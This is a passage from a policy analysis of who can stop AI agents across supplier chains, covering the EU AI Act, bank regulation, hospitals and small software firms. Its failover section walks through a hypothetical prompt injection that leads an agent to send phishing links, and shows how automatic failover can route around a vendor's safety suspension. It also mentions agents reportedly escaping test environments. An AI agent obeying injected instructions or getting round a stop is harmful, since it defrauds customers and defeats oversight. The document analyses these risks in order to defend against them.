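The disputes agent is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and investigating a card payment is none of these. But if the bank started using the agent's findings to judge whether customers were creditworthy, Article 25 would make the bank the provider, and the bank would have to guarantee a stop function in software it did not write. The original supplier would have to give the bank information and technical access, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

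None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

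### Why no company sees the whole chain

The AI Act's division of duties relies on somebody being able to tell which company caused a problem. This is difficult, according to *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), because several companies each control one component, data passes between them, and typically none controls the result. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the companies one step beyond. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the limit of this knowledge the "accountability horizon". The disputes bank knows its agent supplier and may know the model vendor, but it may not know which host runs the model this month.

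A large provider also depends much less on any one customer than the customer depends on it. It can therefore write a contract that lets it change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when customers use it. The bank, by contrast, has the responsibility but no power to withdraw the model or keep it running.

Cobbe and colleagues objected that, under a draft of the AI Act, a customer that repurposed a system would become responsible for training and testing it had no part in, while the developer would have no obligations. The final Act partly addresses this objection by requiring the original provider to help and giving model vendors duties of their own, but the customer still takes on the provider's role.

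General-purpose models make the problem worse than it was with older AI. A company that commissioned a credit-scoring system often worked with the developer, so both could foresee most of what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that a general-purpose model's developer is much further from the eventual harm, with more companies in between and less clarity about who does what. Researchers have also done relatively little to document which organisations supply which others, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*.

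Agents also take actions that none of the companies chose in advance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that a harmful action can result from several companies' individually reasonable choices. The vendor might train its model to help customers who are upset, the supplier might tell it to settle small claims quickly, and the bank might set the refund limit at £250. Together, these choices make it easier for a fraudster to get a £240 refund by telling a sad story. The paper proposes keeping the bank primarily responsible while also regulating its suppliers. Microsoft helped fund the research, though a proposal to regulate AI suppliers hardly favours the company.

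Others would put more of the responsibility on the company that assembled the agent. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats agent software as a proxy for its designer's intentions, so the software should reject false results from its tools and protect the user from harm. The paper leaves the user with final responsibility for choosing to rely on the whole chain. This division is clear, but it asks a lot of a small agent supplier whose vendor changes the model without notice. *Law at the Speed of AI* takes nearly the opposite view, that owning a deployed system should not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control.

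One could also try to calculate each company's share. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes scoring each party from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of responsibility for a harmful event, with a weight for each dimension. Here are invented scores for the night when the disputes agent paid fraudsters £4,100:

| Company | Control over the payment (weight 0.6) | Ability to foresee the trick (weight 0.4) | Share of responsibility |
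|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.8 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Agent supplier | 0.2 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Model vendor | 0 | 0.3 | 12% |

The bank's share is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 56%, or about £2,300. Swapping the two weights reduces its share to 44%, or about £1,800. Good records of what each component did would make the scores less arbitrary, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and each company will argue for the ones that suit it. The method is more promising for dividing the bill after an incident than for deciding who should act during one.

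### American banks without specific guidance

American bank regulators have not tried to answer these questions for AI agents. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The agencies have signalled that the technology is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, according to Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

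Banks are still responsible for agents that the guidance leaves out. The agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties covers a bank's contract with its agent supplier, and under it a bank remains responsible for the safety of any activity it outsources. Harker (2026), who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely. But banks could prepare more easily if they knew in advance what examiners would want to see, such as the ability to stop an agent within ten minutes.

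On 24 September, 26 state and territorial attorneys general, led by New York's Letitia James, published a letter urging Congress to regulate AI immediately. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", according to Connecticut Daily Intel's *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). They were reacting to reports of agents escaping their test environments, and they wanted federal safety rules for the most advanced systems. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, wants states to keep their own AI laws and to have the power to enforce federal ones, according to his office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

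Pape presents the letter as the opposite of the agencies' approach, and the attorneys general do want rules now, while the agencies have held back. But the agencies' guidance is for banks, and the letter is mainly about AI developers. Congress could give the attorneys general everything they asked for without settling who must be able to stop a bank's disputes agent.

Senator Mark Warner (2026) came closer to that question in a June letter arguing that AI agents in finance should owe a duty of loyalty to whomever they act for. But the disputes agent acts for the bank, so loyalty alone would not protect a customer whose claim the bank would rather refuse. Software also cannot pay damages, so the law would have to make a company liable for an agent's disloyalty.

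The agencies' position may not last. In October, six people familiar with the matter said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

### Three ways to match duty with power

Lawmakers, regulators and banks could close the gap between responsibility and control by giving the deployer its own shutdown control, contractually requiring the vendor to stop the agent on request, or placing a legal duty on the vendor. Suppose the fraudsters return with new wording, and the disputes agent again pays them £4,100 a night.

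| Approach | Who acts | Who pays | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has its own stop | The bank's duty manager revokes the agents' tokens | The bank, for staff, controls and losses before the stop | The fault in the model, the same fraud at other banks, and any withdrawal by the vendor |
| A contract requires a stop on request | The supplier, which passes the request to the vendor if necessary | The bank, through higher fees; the supplier, up to a limit, if it is late | Unanswered calls, insolvency, government orders and losses above the limit |
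| The law places a duty on the vendor | The vendor investigates, warns its customers and repairs or suspends the model | The vendor at first, then all its customers through prices | Errors in the bank's own settings, downloaded models, and customers left waiting after a suspension |

Giving the company that uses an agent its own way to stop it works for the disputes agent but not for a finished service such as the debt-collection example. Regulators could require a bank to keep control of the credentials for any agent that can move money or change customers' records. This would rule out some finished services unless their suppliers redesigned them.

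Under a contract, the agent supplier would have to get a matching promise from the vendor. It would also need a separate account for each bank, so that the vendor could act on one bank's request without cutting off the others.

Compensation is a weak substitute for stopping the agent promptly. Suppose the bank has no switch of its own and the supplier ignores its calls from Friday evening until Monday morning. Three nights of fraud cost £12,300. If the contract limits compensation to one month's fee of £10,000, the bank loses £2,300 and still has to explain the incident to its regulator. The contract is more useful for requiring the supplier to do things the bank cannot do itself, such as saving the record of what the agent read and preventing failover to an untested model.

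**A duty on the vendor** is the only one of the three that could protect every bank using the faulty model at once. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act and the oversight of critical providers would each impose part of this duty. Since the vendor may not recognise the fraud until a bank reports it, a useful law would require it to accept such reports, investigate them within a fixed time and tell its other customers what it found.

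A badly designed duty could make vendors too quick to withdraw models. If the law fines a vendor for harm but not for outages, suspending the model is safer for the vendor even when its customers have no fallback. The law could reduce this problem by requiring a proportionate response, such as blocking the fraudsters' wording before suspending the whole model.

Existing liability law covers little of this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software and components liable without proof of fault, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover the bank's financial loss. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how far existing American law holds a developer liable for its agents. It will reveal less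 about supply chains divided between companies, because OpenAI both developed and ran those agents.

The bank needs its own way to shut the system down, whatever else it arranges or the law provides, because £4,100 leaves every night while the other companies investigate. The contract and the vendor's duty matter more for getting the system repaired than for stopping it.

### Blaming firms for what they cannot control

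Many people think it unfair to punish a bank for another company's fault. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, writes that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and have no real insight into. Fining the bank also won't improve the model if the vendor doesn't care about losing that bank's business. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, which makes risk management less effective when the users lack practical control.

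The usual reply is that the bank did have some control, because it chose to buy the agent, connected it to payments and signed the contract. Holding the bank responsible gives it a reason to demand better terms or not to buy, whereas a bank that could blame the vendor might choose the cheapest agent and ask few questions.

Cloud computing offers some evidence for this reply. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that outsourcing companies began offering special terms for financial firms after the FCA made banks secure access, cooperation and disclosure from their suppliers. A supplier could not easily refuse when every bank needed the same clause. But those clauses concern information and access, which are easy to promise. According to the paper, vendors will probably resist promising how agents will behave, because that is so hard to predict.

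Holding a bank responsible for its agent can also discourage it from monitoring the agent closely. Close monitoring produces evidence of the bank's own failures, and one finding of bias could count against it under financial, data protection and AI law at once, whereas a bank that monitors less can more plausibly say it didn't know. Regulators can counter this by being much more lenient with a bank that promptly finds and reports a fault than with one that never looked.

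The objection is strongest when the bank could neither detect nor contain a fault. A regulator should then expect the bank to compensate its customers, but should not fine a bank that took reasonable steps. The objection is weakest when a withdrawal stopped the bank's service, because the bank can prepare for a withdrawal without knowing why it will happen. The bank can also still realistically refuse to buy, because few British financial firms have broadly autonomous agents. Refusing will be less realistic if competitors cut their costs with agents and every supplier uses the same few models.

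### Firms with little bargaining power

A large bank can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a small building society usually gets a standard contract that it can accept or refuse. The building society's own controls also cost more in proportion to its size. If a rota of duty managers who can stop the agent at night costs £60,000 a year, it pays for itself at the large bank by preventing 15 nights of fraud. A building society with 40 disputes a day, a hundredth of the bank's number, might lose only £41 a night, so its rota would need to prevent more than 1,400 nights of fraud.

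The building society could instead use a cheaper control, such as an automatic limit on total refunds that freezes the agent's queue overnight until somebody arrives. It can also carry on without the agent more easily than the large bank. Two investigators can handle all 40 of its disputes, whereas the large bank needs 107 for a ten-day exit, so the building society's manager can turn the agent off without worrying much about the queue.

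Small firms can get better contracts by acting together. A trade association could negotiate standard terms that include a separate key for each agent and a response time in minutes. Regulators could help by publishing a list of what firms should obtain from AI suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that such guidance would make it harder for suppliers to refuse, though it would not oblige them to agree. The minimum controls that JPMorganChase wants for agent suppliers would probably help small firms more than JPMorganChase, which is large enough to negotiate its own.

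Some small banks have a harder problem because they rent their core banking system, the software that holds customers' accounts, from an outside company. If that company also supplies the agent, it may control both the agent's credentials and the payment queue, leaving the bank no separate place to block a refund. Replacing the core system could take years. If the supplier won't provide a stop the bank can use by itself, the bank should let the agent draft decisions but have bank employees post the refunds.

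## Applying bank-style requirements to AI agents elsewhere

Hospitals and software companies also run agents on models they rent from a few vendors, but bank supervisors will not ask them for exit plans. Simply extending the bank rules to them might not work, because those rules rely on conditions that existed in banking long before AI agents.

### What the bank regime depends on

DORA and SS2/21 apply to firms that need a licence, so a supervisor can give those firms orders. The firms list their technology contracts and decide which functions are critical, and examiners can check both. The rules also assume that a firm can find some substitute for a provider it has to leave.

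Two other deployers show how much of what banks require exists elsewhere. An American hospital uses an agent to read 300 referral letters a day and decide which patients doctors should see first. A 12-person company sells booking software to hair salons, and its agent answers support requests and changes settings in the salons' accounts.

| Condition | Bank | Hospital | Small software company |
|---|---|---|---|
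| A supervisor can give it orders | Yes | Yes, but several regulators each cover part of its work | Only on general matters such as data protection |
| It has an inventory of contracts | Yes | Often incomplete | Perhaps not, but it would fit on a page |
| It has defined its critical functions | Yes | Yes for clinical work, less often for the AI behind it | Not formally |
| Examiners visit | Routinely | Mostly after a complaint or a breach | No |
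| It has usable substitutes | Often not | Its own staff, if it keeps enough of them | Usually |

In the US, the health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA, the law on protecting patients' information. Unlike bank regulators in Europe, it can act against a technology supplier without first designating it as critical. TechInformed's *HSCC issues healthcare guide for third party AI risk* explains that a software company becomes a "business associate" under HIPAA once it needs patient information to provide its service. In March 2026 the Office announced a settlement with one such company, MMG Fusion, after a breach that affected 15 million people. This power only covers patient information, so the Office could ask how the agent's supplier protects the referral letters, but it isn't responsible for whether the model puts the right patients first.

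Inspection is also weaker. HIPAA requires a contingency plan that covers backups, disaster recovery and emergency operation, but according to the technology vendor Datapath, testing the plan is only "addressable", so a hospital can adopt a reasonable alternative. The health department proposed in January 2025 to make testing mandatory, but the rule was still not final in May 2026, according to Cognetryx (2026), another vendor. The Office does plan to penalise hospitals that lack a detailed risk management plan, as well as those that never analysed their risks properly (Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026)).

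A hospital may not know that it has an AI agent. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), voluntary guidance from an American industry coalition, describes AI arriving in software updates to medical devices and in new features of patient-record systems. In these cases the hospital did not assess the risk because it had never decided to buy AI.

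The salon software company has no examiner, but its founder can turn the agent off without asking anyone, and the staff can answer emails themselves for a week.

Banks often fail the last condition. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports a European Central Bank finding that 82% of the critical functions banks outsourced to external companies were difficult or impossible to substitute. The data are from the end of 2023, before DORA applied, so they don't show whether DORA has helped. But a health regulator that copied the bank rules could not assume that substitutes would appear.

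### Five requirements that could transfer

The deployer would start with a register recording each agent's task, the systems it can change, its supplier, the model and host behind it, the fallback, and the person who can stop it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a similar register for regulated firms, organised by the services that depend on AI. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to ask suppliers for an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and outside services inside a product. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, gives another reason for a register: "agent sprawl", in which a firm creates agents faster than anyone keeps track of them.

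One hospital's register would show only that hospital's dependence on its vendors. A health department could combine the registers to find the vendors that hospitals share, as EU financial authorities do with firms' registers.

The deployer would also need a stop that it alone controls, that works without anyone else's help, and that nobody else can undo. The supplier and vendor could keep their own switches. ESMA already asks for nearly this in its trading briefing, and IMDA recommends two of the necessary parts in its advice on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. It says the agent should have its own identity and credentials, and the surrounding system should enforce human approval, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions.

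A hospital would find bank-style requirements hard to meet if the agent is a feature of its patient-record system. The hospital's only way to turn the agent off may be a settings page that the supplier controls. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so an update might turn the agent back on. The hospital should test the shutdown again after every major update.

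Critical functions would need a tested switch-over. Shelby sorts AI dependencies by how important they are and by what happens without them. A "substitutable" dependency has an alternative model or provider, a "degradable" one can fall back on staff or simple rules, and an "irreducible" one has no fallback. The referral agent is degradable as long as nurses can still sort the letters.

The number of nurses depends on how long letters can wait. The disputes bank could tolerate a backlog of 8,000 cases, but any of the hospital's 300 daily letters could be an urgent referral, so somebody has to read them all every day. If a nurse can sort 60 a day, the hospital needs five nurses from the first morning, however quickly it can find another agent. The American Hospital Association tells hospitals to prepare to lose critical outside technology for 30 days or longer. Five nurses working for 30 days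 is 150 nurse-days.

Shelby would also count a service as failed once its answers become bad enough, even if it never goes offline. Software that only measures outages would not detect a model that gradually starts ranking chest pain below back pain. The hospital could have a nurse check 20 letters a day, and switch over if the agent misses an agreed number of urgent ones.

The fourth part is notice of withdrawal where safety allows. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends contracts that provide at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a product's end of life, and suggests 30 days' notice of routine updates. An agent supplier can promise 12 months' notice for its own product but not for the model inside it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted only 14 months in total. The supplier could realistically promise to replace the model and give hospitals time to test the replacement.

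Emergencies need a different rule. The AI Kill Switch Act requires notice only where it is practical. The British shutdown amendment would do the same for data centre operators and let them challenge a decision in the High Court, according to TechRound. A vendor that can't safely give notice could still explain afterwards what was wrong and which of its other models have the same fault, because customers need to know that before choosing a replacement.

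Finally, someone would have to oversee the few vendors on which many deployers rely. The EU already has part of this oversight. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026. Later that month it asked some of them how they prevent theft of their models, what access outside evaluators get, and how they monitor use (Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026)). These questions are mostly about safety, and a hospital would also want someone to ask about continuity, as a financial overseer would.

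| Part of the package | Who could enforce it at the hospital | Who could enforce it at the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Health department | Large customers |
| Exclusive stop | Health department for patient data; accreditation bodies for the rest | Large customers and insurers |
| Tested switch-over | The same bodies | Nobody, unless a customer's critical work depends on the agent |
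| Notice of withdrawal | The hospital, through its contract, or a law on vendors | A law on vendors |
| Vendor oversight | An AI regulator, or a health regulator with new powers | An AI regulator |

The company benefits most from the last two rows because it can't negotiate with a large vendor and doesn't have to do anything to get the protection. But a health regulator focused on continuity and an AI regulator focused on safety could give the same vendor conflicting orders, so the law should specify whose order prevails.

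### How failover can undo a safety stop

Under the package, deployers should be ready to stop an agent and to replace its model. In badly designed software, the replacement mechanism can prevent them from stopping the agent. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a support request, and the salon company's agent starts sending the salons' customers links to a fake payment page.

1. The model vendor's monitoring system flags the messages, and the vendor suspends the company's account.
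2. The agent's next request returns an error saying that access is forbidden.
3. The company's gateway, the software that routes requests to models, treats every error as an outage. It sends the same request to a second vendor, along with the history of the task, which includes the attacker's instructions.
4. The second vendor's model receives what looks like a half-finished mailing and writes the next message.
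5. The agent's credential for the messaging system still works, so the message goes out.

The first vendor believes it has stopped the fraud, and the company's dashboard shows no downtime. The second model might refuse, but that isn't a reliable safeguard because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, shows how this could happen. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* explains that when a request to an OpenAI model fails and the conditions for failover are met, the gateway retries the request with the same model on Microsoft's cloud. The errors that can trigger this retry include 401 and 403, standard web codes for a caller that has not proved its identity or lacks permission. If at least 40% of OpenAI traffic fails within a minute, all of it moves to Microsoft's copy for at least 20 minutes.

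Salesforce built this failover system for outages, which it says happen at least once or twice a quarter, and it handles them well. Microsoft might also block a customer that OpenAI had suspended. But a gateway that treats a deliberate decision to deny access like an outage can override that decision, and the risk will grow when Salesforce adds models from other vendors, as it plans to do.

Gartner's *First Take* on the AI Kill Switch Act similarly recommends that firms be able to swap "Model A" for "Model B", or for an open-source model on their own servers, if the government orders a vendor to take a model offline. This is sensible when the fault lies in Model A, but it would be dangerous if the government issued the order because of what the firm's own agent was doing.

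What should happen to a task therefore depends on why the model stopped answering:

| Reason | What to do with the task |
|---|---|
| Outage | Continue on the backup |
| Retirement | Continue on a tested replacement |
| Fault in the model | Pause, then continue on a model without that fault |
| Government order against the model | Continue on a model the order doesn't cover, if the task itself is safe |
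| Harmful conduct by this agent | Stop the task and revoke the agent's credentials |

### Keeping a stopped task stopped

The easiest remedy is for the software to distinguish "stop the task" from "replace the model." Vendors could agree on a distinct error for a safety stop, and gateways could respond to it by freezing the task and alerting a person. A vendor might hesitate to send an attacker such a clear signal, though the attacker would soon notice that the agent had stopped. Without waiting for vendors to agree, a company can allow failover only after a timeout or a server error and treat every refusal as a stop. An expired password would then halt the agent until somebody renewed the password, which is annoying but safe.

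A company could instead require human approval before every failover. With four to eight outages a year and 20 minutes for someone to respond to each, this would add 80 to 160 minutes of downtime a year. The hospital's referral agent could easily wait 20 minutes, but an agent that blocks stolen cards could not. IMDA points out that people who have to approve too much start approving automatically. An employee who sees only "Primary model unavailable. Switch?" will click yes, so the request should include why the first vendor refused.

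Approval also helps when nobody knows whether an action has already happened. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with scripted requests and simulated tool suppliers, without an AI model. In 150 test cases, a supplier carried out an action but did not return a valid confirmation. Software that always retried with the next supplier repeated the action every time. Their own design stopped and avoided all the duplicates, but it also stopped in 50 cases where the action had not happened and a retry would have been safe. At the disputes bank, always retrying would pay some customers twice, while stopping would make some wait. A person could avoid both problems by checking the account.

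Neither remedy stops a customer who deliberately moves a harmful agent to another vendor. To prevent this, the first vendor would have to send the others a stop notice with enough detail to recognise the task, and that detail might include a patient's letter or a company's confidential work. Vendors could instead share a fingerprint of the attacker's wording, but a small change in the wording might defeat it.

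Competition law is a bigger obstacle. If rival vendors tell one another which customers to refuse, this may look like a boycott. A mistaken notice could also cut the salon company off from every good model within an hour. An independent body could reduce these risks by receiving the notices, removing customers' names where possible and hearing appeals. Each vendor would then decide on its own what to do. Even so, sharing notices makes sense only for serious attacks, whereas every company with a backup model should distinguish a refusal from an outage.

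### What compliance would cost

Spending on DORA gives some idea of what the full bank regime costs. In a Deloitte survey, 64% of financial firms planned to spend between €2 million and €5 million on complying, and 17% could not give a figure. In a later survey, 96% had an estimate, and most were still in that range, according to The Next Web (2026). Figures were lower in a survey of 350 security chiefs by Rubrik, a data security company. Over two years, 47% of the British businesses and 38% of the EU businesses had spent more than €1 million on DORA and the PRA's requirements (Infosecurity Magazine's *DORA Compliance Costs Soar Past €1m for Many UK and EU Businesses*).

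Deloitte and Rubrik both sell products or services that help with compliance. The figures cover all of DORA, including security testing and incident reporting, so the cost of its rules on outside providers alone would be lower. But the sums would still ruin a 12-person company.

A much smaller version might take the salon company three days a year: half a day for the register, a day to give each agent its own credential, half a day to fix the failover settings, and two half-day drills. At £400 a day, this would cost £1,200. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* offers free guidance on writing and rehearsing the manual procedures. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also has a shorter list of questions for small and rural organisations. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to consider the burden on small businesses when deciding whom to cover.

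The company could also limit the strictest controls to the riskiest work. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, did this with an agent that handles IT requests. The agent completes the 60% of requests that are easy to reverse, such as password resets. For another 30%, it proposes fixes that an engineer must approve, and it does not work on the remaining 10%. Replacing the old ticketing system saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees, far more than a few days of drills would cost.

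For the hospital, the main expense is staff. If it bought the agent to replace five nurses who each cost $100,000 a year, keeping them all as a fallback would cost $500,000 a year and cancel the saving. It could give them other work and call them back in an emergency, but that other work would then stop. Shelby warns that a firm with a customer-service agent may be similarly tempted to gradually cut the contact centre its fallback depends on.

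### Where the package could fail

Many plans would exist only on paper. This is already a problem in finance. Only 8% of firms in Deloitte's first survey fully complied with DORA's testing rules, and only 8% with its rules on outside providers. A 2026 benchmarking exercise by KPMG found that firms' testing still fell short in intensity and frequency, and that their exit strategies were among the areas under most pressure. Even software that checks plans can miss an empty one. Waghmare and Sufi's validator accepted a record of a successful change of supplier that contained no tests, because its rule was that every test had to pass, and a record with no tests has no failures.

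Inspectors could reduce this problem by asking for a demonstration. An inspector at the hospital might ask staff to turn off the referral agent at 10 a.m., then count the letters the nurses sort by noon. If the nurses manage 12 an hour between them instead of the planned 40, the hospital has what Shelby calls a fictional fallback. This check wouldn't work at the salon company, because no inspector will ever visit it.

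The rules could also entrench large vendors. When PwC Luxembourg surveyed financial firms, 26% expected to drop at least one technology provider in 2025 for not complying with DORA, compared with 2% that had done so the year before (Investment Officer's *Dora sparks ICT shakeout* (2025)). Small providers have less money for lawyers and auditors, though the survey doesn't show that the dropped providers were small. Regulators could limit the harm by applying the heaviest duties only to vendors that many deployers rely on, much as the AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies with large AI revenues. A tested switch-over also makes it easier to leave a large vendor, but it won't help a new vendor much if cautious hospitals all choose the same two companies for their main model and backup.

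A backup gives attackers more targets, because the second vendor needs access to some of the same data and the second agent needs credentials. This matters especially in healthcare, where a third of 831 ransomware incidents that providers reported between 2016 and 2024 involved a business associate, according to TechInformed. If, for illustration, each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, using two independent vendors raises the chance of at least one to 3.96%. The hospital can reduce the risk by testing the backup on made-up letters and issuing its credentials only when it switches over, or it can avoid adding a vendor by using nurses as the backup.

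The hardest objection to answer is that there may be no equally good substitute. A second contract is often available. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, includes a chart in which the share of enterprises running three or more model families rises from 68% to 81%. But the second model may be less capable, and staff may do the work worse than either model. This is tolerable for most work, such as the salon company's, whose customers can put up with slower replies for a few weeks.

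A fallback that is less accurate than the agent is less tolerable in medicine. Suppose the referral agent correctly identifies 98% of urgent letters and the nurses identify 93%. If 20 of the 300 daily letters are urgent, the agent misses 0.4 a day on average and the nurses miss 1.4. Turning the agent off for 30 days would then mean about 30 more missed urgent cases. The hospital should still stop an agent that has become worse than the nurses, but stopping it over a minor fault could do more harm than the fault. Requiring a fallback can't remove that dilemma, but it can make the hospital measure both error rates before it has to choose.

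### Standards, contracts, insurance and liability

Measures other than regulation can also get firms to prepare. They differ in how well they ensure that a firm can stop an agent and that it can carry on without the agent's supplier.

| Approach | Stopping the agent | Carrying on without the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Clear advice, but nobody checks | Clear advice, but testing is easy to skip |
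| Procurement terms | Strong, if the buyer has bargaining power | Good for planned exits, weak against insolvency or a government order |
| Insurance | Strong, if insurers ask for proof | Pays for some losses but does not do the work |
| Liability | A good incentive for firms that can afford to pay | Weak, unless customers can claim for the interruption |

Voluntary standards are the quickest to write and revise. The IMDA framework and the American hospital guide both appeared in spring 2026, and the US standards agency NIST began work in April on guidance for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act would add voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. These documents would help hospitals that already want to prepare, but they give little incentive to those that would rather spend the money elsewhere.

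Buyers can make the same advice binding through procurement. PwC found that 68% of financial firms require DORA compliance from any provider that supports a critical function, so the rules already affect companies that no bank supervisor licenses. TechTarget recommends that firms consider writing the ability to intervene in an AI system into vendor contracts before any law requires it. A large hospital group is much better placed to get such terms than a single salon.

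Insurance might reach the small firms that regulators don't. Gartner expects clients, and possibly insurers, to ask whether a firm can stop its AI and protect their data if the provider shuts down or the AI "goes rogue". An insurer could offer a lower premium to a company that runs two shutdown drills a year, and would have a financial reason to check that it did. Insurers would be much more reluctant to cover a long withdrawal of the AI service, since one vendor's failure could produce claims from thousands of policyholders on the same day. A payment three months later also would not help the hospital sort its referrals in the meantime.

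Liability gives a firm a reason to stop a harmful agent but may discourage it from preparing a replacement, because the replacement could cause harm too. Liability also has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt before it could compensate anyone. A customer's demands are more likely to make the salon company act. If a hotel chain wants the booking software for its 200 salons, it can require a separate credential for the agent, a stop within ten minutes and no failover after a refusal. The salon company would probably make those changes for all its customers, since maintaining two versions of the software would cost more.
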